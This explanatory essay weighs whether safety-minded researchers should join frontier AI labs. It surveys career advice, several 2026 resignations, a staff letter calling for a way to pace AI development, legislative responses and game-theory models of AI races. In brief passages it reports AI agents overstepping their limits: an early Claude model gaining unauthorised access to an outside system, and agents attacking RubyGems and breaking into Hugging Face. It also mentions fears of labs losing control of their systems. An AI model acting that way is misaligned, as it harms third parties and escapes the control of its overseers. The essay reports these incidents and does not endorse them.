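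80,000 Hours' career advice now gives less weight to influencing a lab's decisions as a reason to join. The original version of *Should you work at a leading AI lab?* listed the possibility of shaping the lab's approach among the advantages, but the summary of the 2024 version leaves it out. The article now says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason you take a role there", though it can be a bonus. It predicts that internal complaints, whistleblowing and resignations will often make no difference or even backfire. It also says criticism is more persuasive from an employee who is very good at their job, which means a researcher may have to help the company succeed before it will listen to her.

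80,000 Hours sounded more hopeful in 2026. Its *What should you do next?* tells people at frontier companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". One of its examples is a group of OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. It also cites two people who left OpenAI. Jade Leung is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo founded a research group that forecasts AI progress. Their careers suggest that having worked at a lab can be valuable, but they did the work that 80,000 Hours praises after they left.

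One argument for joining a lab is that it builds career capital, meaning the skills, contacts and reputation that make someone more effective later. 80,000 Hours thinks this can matter more than direct impact for people early in their careers. It quotes an anonymous adviser who noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021. By the adviser's reasoning, one more person working on capabilities would add only about a six-thousandth to the field, while the experience might produce a future leader in AI safety. 80,000 Hours finds some merit in this argument but worries that people could use such reasoning to justify unethical actions. Glover's example of bandits who each steal a tiny amount from many victims also applies, because a six-thousandth of a very large harm may not be small.

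Career capital also helps only if the person eventually uses it. Labs pay well and often reward people for staying longer, which keeps some employees from leaving when they think they should. Governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in a lab. Rogero doubts that people need the training at all. He argues that anyone a lab would hire as a machine-learning researcher can probably already do good research elsewhere, and that labs offer little mentoring.

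The most ambitious reason for joining is to strengthen a more responsible lab. If one company is much more responsible than its rivals, helping it raise money or recruit engineers could lower the overall risk, which would justify almost any job there. But not every lab can be much more responsible than its rivals, and job-seekers aren't in a good position to judge which one is. Employees who describe a company's good intentions are usually honest, but they work there partly because they believe in it. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends judging a company by decisions that required it to give something up, rather than by statements. It thinks the main effect of most lab jobs is to speed up powerful AI, and it advises against them for anyone who doesn't have great trust in the company's leadership.

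### Two people who joined Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) is a candid explanation of why he joined a frontier lab. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, where he studied the risk of AI catastrophe. He joined Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He thought he was unusually well suited to the job, and he wanted direct experience of a process he had been writing about.

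He joined Anthropic even though he thinks AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing this or playing an important part in it. He says that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would allow any company to build superintelligence with today's knowledge. He thinks the only viable justification for trying is that someone else may do it anyway.

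Carlsmith also raises a good objection to his own job. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions wouldn't help with those. He gives this some weight, but he thinks that even an obedient AI could do great harm if people asked for the wrong thing, as King Midas did, and that the instructions also affect other dangers, such as misuse by people seeking power.

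Carlsmith tentatively believes that Anthropic does more good than harm. He feels worse when he imagines the world without it, though he admits that one must also imagine what its staff would be doing instead. Even if the company did more harm than good, he doesn't think that would settle whether he should work there. Employees normally strengthen what an organisation is already doing, but a particular job can push the other way. He leaves open the full argument about whether such work is morally permissible, and relies on a strong intuition that it is right for at least some people he knows. Readers who don't know those people, or who share Williams's doubts, have less reason to be persuaded.

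Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and once sat on OpenAI's board, joined Anthropic in early 2025. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is the company's president and one of its founders. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he says nonprofits can offer neutrality, but nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked, so he had less to lose by joining. He doesn't think everyone concerned about AI should make the same choice.

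Besides backing the race to the top, Karnofsky wants Anthropic to tell the world what its models are doing and to make safety measures so cheap and practical that competitors adopt them. He compares this to campaigns for cage-free eggs, in which activists got pledges from grocers and fast-food companies because the change was cheap and the companies disliked bad publicity. He thinks regulation would achieve more, and that nobody can get the risk from AI really low without government policy, but he considers company pledges much easier to win.

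He also denies that working at a competitive lab is like breaking a truce, because he thinks too many developers don't believe in the danger, or don't care about it, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. If everyone who shared his fears left the industry, he expects that AI progress would slow only slightly. In the worked example, this would reduce the harm of joining, because one more employee would hardly speed up the race. But it also limits the benefit, because developers who don't believe in the danger have little reason to copy a burdensome precaution. Karnofsky said he would be very surprised if Musk secretly wanted everyone to slow down. Musk has since endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, without naming a policy.

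Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that it was unwise for AI companies to make ironclad promises, because a promise may later turn out to be a bad one. Much of his work at the time concerned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, including what its next version might look like. Seven months after the interview, the company replaced its promise to pause with a conditional one. The interview doesn't prove that he caused this, and he was open about his view. But a worried insider can sincerely favour loosening a promise that worried outsiders are relying on, so knowing how many safety-minded people work at a lab isn't enough to tell which decisions they will support.

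The advice and the two explanations come from closely connected sources. Karnofsky co-founded the foundation that is 80,000 Hours' largest funder, Carlsmith worked at that foundation, and both men joined the company that Karnofsky's wife co-founded. 80,000 Hours and Karnofsky disclose these connections, but the agreement among all three is still weaker evidence than agreement among strangers would be.

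### Four objections and the replies

Rogero mainly disputes the idea that an insider can sound the alarm. He expects labs to restrict their most important information to senior staff, and to tighten those restrictions as the stakes rise. A new recruit is unlikely to know more than the worried people already there. An employee can usually blow the whistle only once, because even if the law prevents the company from firing them, managers can keep them away from sensitive work. The employee may therefore wait for perfect evidence, which may never come because danger could grow gradually without any single event that would convince a politician.

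Defenders reply that outsiders can't report what they never see, and that insiders can leave written records of their warnings even if they can't stop a project. Worried staff may also influence colleagues in ordinary conversation, since an engineer who eats lunch with someone who fears AI will find that fear harder to dismiss. These are reasonable arguments for having some worried people inside, but Rogero's argument is about the benefit of adding one more, which is smaller if several people already there have better access than the newcomer would.

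Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks people underestimate how much money and status will change their judgement. When she worked on wild animal welfare, she considered a similar strategy of getting sympathetic people into American government agencies, where they could nudge policy when the time came. After interviewing people and studying historical cases, she decided against it because employees tended to absorb an agency's values before they could change anything, and even fairly senior ones had little freedom to act. She guesses that, at best, one in ten safety researchers who join a lab would still be able to play the role they planned.

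If that guess is right, joining would do more harm than good in the worked example. If nine in ten recruits ended up no more likely to change the decision than the original replacement, recruits' average chance of changing it would be 2.3% instead of 5%. The benefit would fall from 0.6 points to 0.06, far below the added risk of 0.3. With the example's numbers, joining helps only if a recruit has a better than even chance of keeping her judgement.

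Elmore's one in ten is a guess, though, and its critics point to people who took well-paid jobs in order to donate and, as far as anyone can tell, often kept their values. Lab employees can also take precautions. 80,000 Hours advises them to save money and to keep friends whose income doesn't depend on the company. Carlsmith had already published his main views, and he secured the freedom to write about AI without Anthropic's approval unless the subject is his work there. He also intends to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see his shares lose value. One commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he would take shares at all, since he might conclude that further training was unsafe and lose a huge sum by saying so. Refusing the shares would remove that conflict of interest more reliably than preparing to lose them.

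Remmelt Ellen, an organiser in the AI safety community, objects that safety work helps labs grow, because a model that follows instructions is easier to sell. Safety teams also make a company look responsible, which can help it avoid stricter rules and recruit idealistic engineers. Ellen complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board presented lab vacancies, including one in IT support, as handpicked ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems. He says the organisation removed one engineering job and left most of the others.

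80,000 Hours concedes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, has arguably sped up the whole field as well as making models easier to control. It still guesses that much alignment research lowers risk overall. Carlsmith adds that delaying AI is mostly useful because it gives people time to learn how to make it safe, so somebody has to do that research. His argument supports doing the research, but not necessarily at a lab. Asked whether he would prefer labs to have no safety staff, Ellen said he would welcome staff who narrowed what the systems were for. He objected to people in nearly ceremonial jobs who couldn't hope to keep up with the growth of the models.

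Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, points to unfilled senior posts in government and nonprofits. Replaceability favors these posts over lab jobs, because someone who takes a post that would otherwise stay empty has no replacement to outperform. Suppose the researcher in the worked example could take such a post without adding to the risk. She would need only a 1.5% chance of changing the decisive choice to match the 0.3 points she gained by joining the lab, where she had a 5% chance.

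An unfilled post outside the labs may offer less influence than it seems to, since governments can't match the labs' salaries and outsiders often have worse access to new models. It's also unclear how many more safety researchers the labs need. The researcher who listed the arguments before joining one thought far more people wanted safety jobs at the labs than the labs could hire, while 80,000 Hours says these jobs can be very hard to fill. Both could be right if the labs have plenty of promising beginners to choose from but few experienced candidates. Irving's point would then apply most strongly to experienced researchers, whom governments also need. Carlsmith accepts that safety talent may be too concentrated at Anthropic, but he joined because he thought his particular work was more valuable there.

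### Deciding when to leave

Leike left OpenAI when his team couldn't get the computing power it needed, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has called on researchers to leave the labs. People who defend staying agree that researchers should leave if their work turns out to be harmful. This is hard to recognise because a job can change gradually, while salary, friendships and habit make it harder to leave. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try for other roles, and it tells employees to watch for similar changes after they join.

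Carlsmith says he would see it as a strong reason to leave if he could no longer do the public writing he wants to do. He also says there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. He doesn't say how he would know that the time had come, and a reader asked him about this. Others suggest that people who join labs should announce in advance which events would make them reconsider and which would make them resign. Karnofsky's warning about company promises applies to these announcements too, since circumstances change and a commitment made today may look foolish in two years. But an employee who abandons a public commitment at least has to explain why to friends outside the lab.

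## Resignations and collective appeals by lab staff in 2026

Several researchers resigned in 2026 and published their reasons. Many more stayed and signed a joint letter. Someone who resigns gives up their influence inside the lab, so a resignation reduces the danger only if the lab loses work it needs or other people act on what the former employee tells them.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, left the company on 9 February. His letter to colleagues warned that "the world is in peril", though not only from AI, and said he had seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, called it "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma named no decision he objected to, so Anthropic had nothing to answer or correct.

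Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week with a more specific complaint. In a *New York Times* essay, summarised in Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, she objected to the company's exploration of advertising in ChatGPT. People tell the chatbot about their illnesses and relationships, and she feared that an advertising business would find ways to use those confidences to influence them. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) described her departure, Sharma's, and those of two xAI co-founders as a "wave". But Sharma's and Hitzig's resignations had little in common beyond their timing, and neither researcher asked colleagues to act together.

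### The July letter

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter with many signatories, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories published it on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. They warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The letter doesn't list the tools, but one example would be a way to check that a rival has stopped a training run.

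*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes an appeal that 1,134 people signed on its first day. The total later reached 1,386. The signatories included Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google. Leike, who had left OpenAI in protest in 2024, signed as an Anthropic employee.

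OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. OpenAI told CNN that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Meta declined to comment. So many executives signed that the letter can't be an example of staff overcoming their employers' resistance. It also required no immediate change from the companies, because it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

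The letter's modesty probably explains the number of signatures. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, calls it the most important open letter in years. He points out that people could sign it without believing a slowdown was already necessary or agreeing about how bad things might get. The signatories' personal comments differed widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and wanted to slow it down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes others who were much less sure, including Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

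John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at the AI lab Thinking Machines, said the letter helped establish "common knowledge". In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters in a race because a researcher who would like to slow down may keep going only because she assumes people at rival labs don't want to. After the letter, she knows more than a thousand of them want at least the option of slowing down, and they know the same about her. But a rival who wants a slowdown might still cheat on an agreement, so the signatories also need the tools they asked for.

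### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and announced it on X. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that Coxon said OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing anyway because they trusted nobody else to be careful.

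Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an interview that the Greek site Reporter.gr summarises, that he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere but still concluded that no company could responsibly build AGI without government intervention or an industry-wide slowdown.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would happen later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also thought that paranoia about OpenAI and China, which sometimes seemed excessive, helped people justify pushing ahead. His post is useful evidence of what people inside the labs believe, but it doesn't prove that either company had broken a rule.

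His posts, which Yeniçağ published in Turkish translation in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, also criticise the reasoning behind the race. He thought it arrogant for a private company's staff to take such a gamble, and said that anyone hurrying to solve alignment should first be extremely confident that there is no better course. He was optimistic about coordination because the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American labs more feasible. He was less hopeful about avoiding a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

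Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had attacked that company too. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing for Anthropic, though it doesn't make his forecast correct.

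Coxon's job also makes his case different from Sharma's. A lab may become less careful when a safety researcher resigns, but Coxon helped build the models, so Anthropic lost some of its ability to make them more powerful without losing any safety staff. One researcher's work is a small loss to a company of that size, though, and his post, which had more than 115 million views by the next day, had a much larger effect than his absence. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged over the following days and that the chief executives' calls for a slowdown contributed to the surge.

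### Agreement from people who stayed

Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 was also public and critical, and he was much more senior than Coxon. But it helped Coxon that the summer's break-ins had made the danger easier to imagine and that people still working at Anthropic immediately agreed with him.

In his reply to Coxon, Hubinger estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade and admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger said Coxon was correct. *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (International Business Times, 2026) reports his less-noticed qualification that he thinks current models pose a relatively low risk and fears future superintelligent systems that can improve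 themselves.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is one person's impression, but if he's right, it is some evidence against the idea that money makes people complacent, since senior staff usually own more shares. However, many of Anthropic's senior staff joined early because they were afraid of AI, so they may have started out more worried than later recruits.

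Hubinger and Marks said all this and kept their jobs. The *New York Times* interviewed a dozen employees across Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, and six people told it that workers were urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged those who remained at the labs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

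### The response from legislators

Politicians responded within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called AI a "catastrophic risk" on a television talk show. The Associated Press reported that Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, said the post was one more reason to pass the AI Kill Switch Bill, which members of both parties already supported.

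Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, published five proposals on 10 September:

- a federal agency for AI, like those for nuclear power and aviation;
- advance certification that developers can contain their systems, including kill switches and a requirement for human permission before a system does any "rewriting", presumably of itself;
- liability for harm by AI agents on the open internet, with compulsory insurance;
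- criminal penalties for releasing a model without certification;
- hearings with researchers, and protection for whistleblowers.

Khanna called Coxon Anthropic's lead safety researcher and credited him with the 10% estimate, but Coxon did pretraining research and the estimate was Hubinger's. The mistake doesn't weaken the proposals, but it suggests that the two men's statements had merged into a single, more impressive one. The proposed criminal penalties would apply only to releasing a system, whereas Coxon was afraid of labs building systems that improve themselves, which they could do without releasing anything.

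*Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) claims that Coxon's resignation post united three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one bill. International Business Times, however, describes Cruz and Sanders as working separately, and both had begun work before Coxon resigned. He therefore seems to have drawn attention to legislation that was already under way.

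Jacob Coxon's clearest effect on a public body was at the New York City Council. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked him to testify on 5 October. The council was considering a package of bills on AI safeguards, and companies also sent representatives to the hearing.

### Joe Benton and the invisible frontier

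Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August, before Coxon resigned. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he explains why he was joining METR. He agrees that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, but his main concern is what outsiders can see.

Benton thinks that people can build the technical means to control the pace of AI, and that even holding progress at its present rate could be a success. But the political will and legal cover are missing. He doubts that voters and politicians will support restraint while the frontier is "invisible to everyone outside the companies". A lab could lose control of its systems, or AI could start improving itself at an explosive rate, without the public ever finding out.

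News from the same week supports him. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 9 September that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to an outside company's system in January. Two days later, researchers said that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software, in May. The public learned of these incidents about eight and four months after they happened. Anthropic itself had apparently only just discovered the January incident, and then expanded its review to about 481 million transcripts. Its employees had the access to find the break-in, but nobody noticed it for months.

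Benton uses "legal cover" to mean protection from competition law, which bars rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce because customers would then pay more for less. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay training their next models, a court might treat that as the same kind of agreement, even if they made it for safety. Benton says companies that agreed to joint restraint would currently risk antitrust liability, and two people with knowledge of the matter told the *New York Times* that the companies feared this too.

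Competition law limits what employees can achieve by organising across companies. Even if staff at every frontier lab persuaded their chief executives to slow down together, the executives might still need the government's assurance that the agreement was lawful before they signed it. But competition law gives them no excuse for refusing to slow down alone, host evaluators or report their own accidents.

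Benton wants the public to demand that labs disclose more about how quickly their models are improving and how close the labs are to recursive self-improvement, report incidents and near-misses more strictly, and undergo independent checks against minimum safety standards. METR's November report on Anthropic contains the kind of information he had in mind, but METR had begun that work before he left the company, so his move didn't cause it. Anthropic's redactions show that even an independent evaluator may be unable to share what it learns.

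### Yoshua Bengio's appeal to leave

On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio (2026) addressed *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He admitted that for years he had played down the danger because he wanted to keep doing research he loved, and he said he was not judging those who stay. He granted that they have "real reasons to continue", above all that they have far more information and resources than the public and can use them to do good.

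He thinks the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main goal of releasing the next model. He had spoken at the UN Security Council alongside Altman and Amodei, whose speeches were very similar to his, but he says their companies don't act as if their leaders believe they have a choice. He also quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who accept that the race is happening, keep their heads down and try to make their own work as safe as possible.

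Bengio doubts that sufficient regulation will arrive in time, even though the companies are asking for it. He asks people to join efforts such as LawZero, his own nonprofit, which he founded in Montreal in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero, but he says that it and similar groups lack time and people.

His doubt about regulation could equally be a reason to stay, because if no law passes in time, the people still inside the labs will make the decisions that matter. In a half-joking essay on Coxon, Alberto imagines the worried employees leaving and the enthusiasts rushing ahead without them. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a more practical reason to stay. According to a summary of his interview with Wiblin, he thinks the companies' own safety teams probably do more than anyone else to make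 AI systems safe in practice.

For Bengio's advice to work, either enough people must leave to slow the labs down, or LawZero and similar groups must develop a safe alternative soon enough for others to adopt it. The first condition is hard to meet by appealing to people who prioritise safety, because the appeal will mostly reach safety researchers. Their departure slows the training of new models only if the lab depends on their work to sell those models, as Ellen believes it does. An appeal that persuaded pretraining researchers such as Coxon to leave would slow the labs more and reduce their caution less.

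### Does loud objection work?

Wiblin wants more staff to object "loudly and clearly", and sometimes to quit and speak out, while journalists, experts and campaigners apply pressure from outside. He says the record of such work is "actually pretty remarkable" given how little effort people have put into it. He argues that many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and that public anger can take effect while legislators are still drafting a bill. His own organisation, 80,000 Hours, is less optimistic in its career advice and expects internal complaints and resignations to fail often.

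One of Wiblin's recent examples only partly supports him. Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal bill that, in his view, would have made it very hard for anyone to stop a dangerous training run. The bill would also have overridden most of the main state laws on AI safety. After critics attacked it online, Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state laws. By Wiblin's account, the changes Anthropic has described would let states set standards for evaluators and make rules about kill switches, but not halt training or deployment, which is the power he cares about most. He predicts that the policy team will probably see reason if staff keep up the pressure, but he doesn't show that employees' objections, rather than public criticism, won the first concession.

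Another of his examples, OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, says more about the risks of being an inconvenient employee than about the rewards.

Some older cases support his argument better. Google dropped a Pentagon contract in 2018 after its staff protested. OpenAI had threatened to take away departing employees' vested shares unless they promised not to criticise it. After Vox reported this, the company withdrew the threat in May 2024 and released former staff from those promises. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign had helped to expose the practice. But more than 600 Google employees failed to stop the company's Pentagon agreement in April 2026, which led to Turner's resignation. Google had already abandoned the weapons principle it adopted after the 2018 protest.

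OpenAI could drop its threat without losing ground to a rival, and Google's 2018 contract was a small part of its business. Delaying a frontier model is much more expensive, and no staff protest alone is publicly known to have forced a lab to do it. A concession may also be badly designed. In his interview with Wiblin, Shah was unenthusiastic about companies making firm safety commitments in response to public or political pressure.

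### What followed and what caused it

Fifteen days after Sharma left, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, and nobody thinks his letter was the reason. Readers should be equally cautious about crediting staff when a company does something that critics like. The table lists the main events from July onwards and the evidence linking each to staff actions.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence of a link with staff action |
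|---|---|---|
| 28 July | OpenAI and Anthropic endorse *Pacing the Frontier* | Direct, but executives had signed the letter themselves |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training | Nolan attributes the labs' pauses partly to rising concern; OpenAI cites the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's cyber capabilities |
| 8 September | Hubinger and Marks voice their fears in public | Direct: they were responding to Coxon |
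| 9 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national safety rules | None known; Pachocki had supported binding rules three days earlier |
| 10 September | Khanna publishes his proposals | Direct: he cites the resignation |
| 11 September | Benton explains why he left | Direct: he says Coxon's resignation made him want to say more then |
| 12 September | Amodei calls on the industry to slow down | Staff were urging executives to pause; Amodei cites the break-in and recursive self-improvement |
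| 28 September | OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra | None known; OpenAI cites its own tests |
| 5 October | New York City Council hearing on AI | Direct for Coxon's testimony, at the speaker's request; the origin of the bills is a separate matter |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays training its next model | None known; Amodei says no particular incident prompted it |

Amodei's September essay is the hardest case to judge. It appeared four days after Coxon resigned, in a week when employees were pressing executives for a pause and Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Some influence is therefore plausible, but Amodei had signed the July letter, so he didn't need Coxon to persuade him that the industry should be able to slow down. The resignation more likely affected when he published, and how willing Altman and Musk were to agree with him in public, than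 what he believed. Testimony from one of the executives, or their messages from that week, could show whether it had either effect.

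## Why one careful lab cannot stop a race, and what a state adds

A chief executive who agrees with every worried employee still has to decide what to do about competitors. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show what that executive controls and what only a state can change.

### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs each decide whether to restrain themselves or to race, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented. The first number in each pair is how well Lab A does by its own standards, and the second is how well Lab B does by its own.

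| | Lab B restrains | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two labs both show restraint, they share a safe and profitable market. If only one races, it takes the customers and the lead. If both race, they take more risks and neither gets ahead.

If Lab B restrains, Lab A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If Lab B races, Lab A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is therefore better for Lab A whatever Lab B does, and the same is true for Lab B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each if both had restrained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

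Suppose a more careful person runs Lab A and gives Lab B's payoff a weight of *w* compared with her own. If Lab B restrains, she values restraint at 3 + 3*w* and racing at 4. If Lab B races, she values restraint at 4*w* and racing at 1 + *w*. In both cases she prefers restraint once *w* is above one third, so she can choose it even if she values her own payoff much more than Lab B's. But Lab B's payoffs are the same as before, so it still races, and her restraint raises what it gets from 1 to 4.

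If both labs had leaders like her, both would hold back without a law. But this requires every competitor to have such a leader, and careful labs can't choose who runs the others.

A state can change the payoffs by punishing labs that race. Suppose the expected penalty is *p*. Racing alone is then worth 4 − *p*, and racing against another racer is worth 1 − *p*. Once *p* is above 1, even a selfish lab does better by showing restraint, whether or not it expects its rival to race. Both labs then get 3, and neither is punished. A selfish lab could therefore sincerely ask for a law that restricts it, provided the law restricts its rival too.

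### What the game leaves out

The expected penalty depends on the chance of getting caught. If inspectors catch one racing lab in four, the penalty has to be worth more than 4, which is everything a lab can gain by racing alone. A small fine wouldn't deter a company worth more than a trillion dollars. A stop order (a legally enforceable order to halt the training or use of a model) might, because it takes away what the lab was racing for.

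Real labs also deal with each other repeatedly, which helps voluntary agreements. Suppose each lab holds back until the other cheats, and then races forever. A lab that cheats gains 1 in the first round and loses 2 in every round after that, so holding back is the better choice if the chance of each further round is above one third. If the other lab takes an extra round to notice, the chance has to be above about 58%. Independent evaluators could therefore help an agreement last, even without the power to punish anyone, by exposing cheating sooner.

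But AI development may have a last round. A lab that expects its next model to put it permanently ahead has little reason to fear what its competitors will do afterwards. Recursive self-improvement makes this belief more plausible, so a lab could keep a promise for years and then break it when it mattered most.

The table also ignores the possibility that a catastrophe would harm both labs. Suppose that if either lab races, each suffers an expected loss of 2. Racing alone is now worth 2, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so neither lab wants to be the first to race. But if one lab races anyway, the other suffers the loss whatever it does, so it may as well race too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

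This version offers the most hope to people who trust voluntary agreements, because labs that share the same fear need only reassurance about one another, and the July letter from lab staff gave them some. But this works only if every lab believes in the danger. A lab that puts the expected loss at 0.5 still gets 3.5 by racing alone, and Karnofsky thinks many developers are in roughly that position. A state's penalty would affect them anyway, because a company can worry about losing its right to train models even if it doesn't fear superintelligence.

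The penalty also has to apply to both labs. If Lab B is in another country, beyond the law's jurisdiction, Lab A restrains itself, Lab B races, and the payoffs are 0 for Lab A and 4 for Lab B. The outcome is the same as when Lab A had a careful leader and there was no law. A national law covers many more developers than one careful leader can influence, but neither can restrain a lab abroad.

### More rivals and more information

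In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model a race among any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

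A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At zero enmity, a team doesn't care who wins, while at an enmity of 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means that skill mostly decides the race, so cutting corners gains a team little.

The next step is to find the model's Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, every team chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. More teams means less safety because recklessness matters only if the reckless team wins. A team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it gives up less by taking a risk that might win it the race.

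Teams that know only their own capability take more risks the weaker they are. If everybody knows everybody's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. Setting *μ* to 2 in the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
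|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Nobody knows the real value of *μ* or *e*, so these numbers are useful for the direction in which they move, not as forecasts. Extra teams usually make disaster more likely. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because extra teams then make it less likely that a weak team taking desperate risks will win.

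Surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions that a team with no information lacks. The leader's behaviour in the last column is close to Anthropic's promise to delay only if it has a significant lead. Armstrong and colleagues would expect such a leader to be careful when it is far ahead and reckless when it isn't.

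Outside evaluators in the labs could limit this harm by reporting mainly on precautions, because the harmful knowledge in the model is about capability. The model leaves out the main purpose of verification, which is to let one team make its own safety depend on proof of another's. It also has no government and no later rounds, and only the winner's AI is dangerous in it, although the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did damage without winning any race.

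The paper suggests building trust between teams, merging them, or having them agree to take more precautions than they would in a race. A law could require those extra precautions even if the teams did not like one another.

### Yudkowsky's argument that only law can work

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for years that friendlier labs won't be enough. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s. According to The Decoder, he considers OpenAI's management noticeably worse than other labs' and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but says "none of this makes a difference" and the law should treat them all alike.

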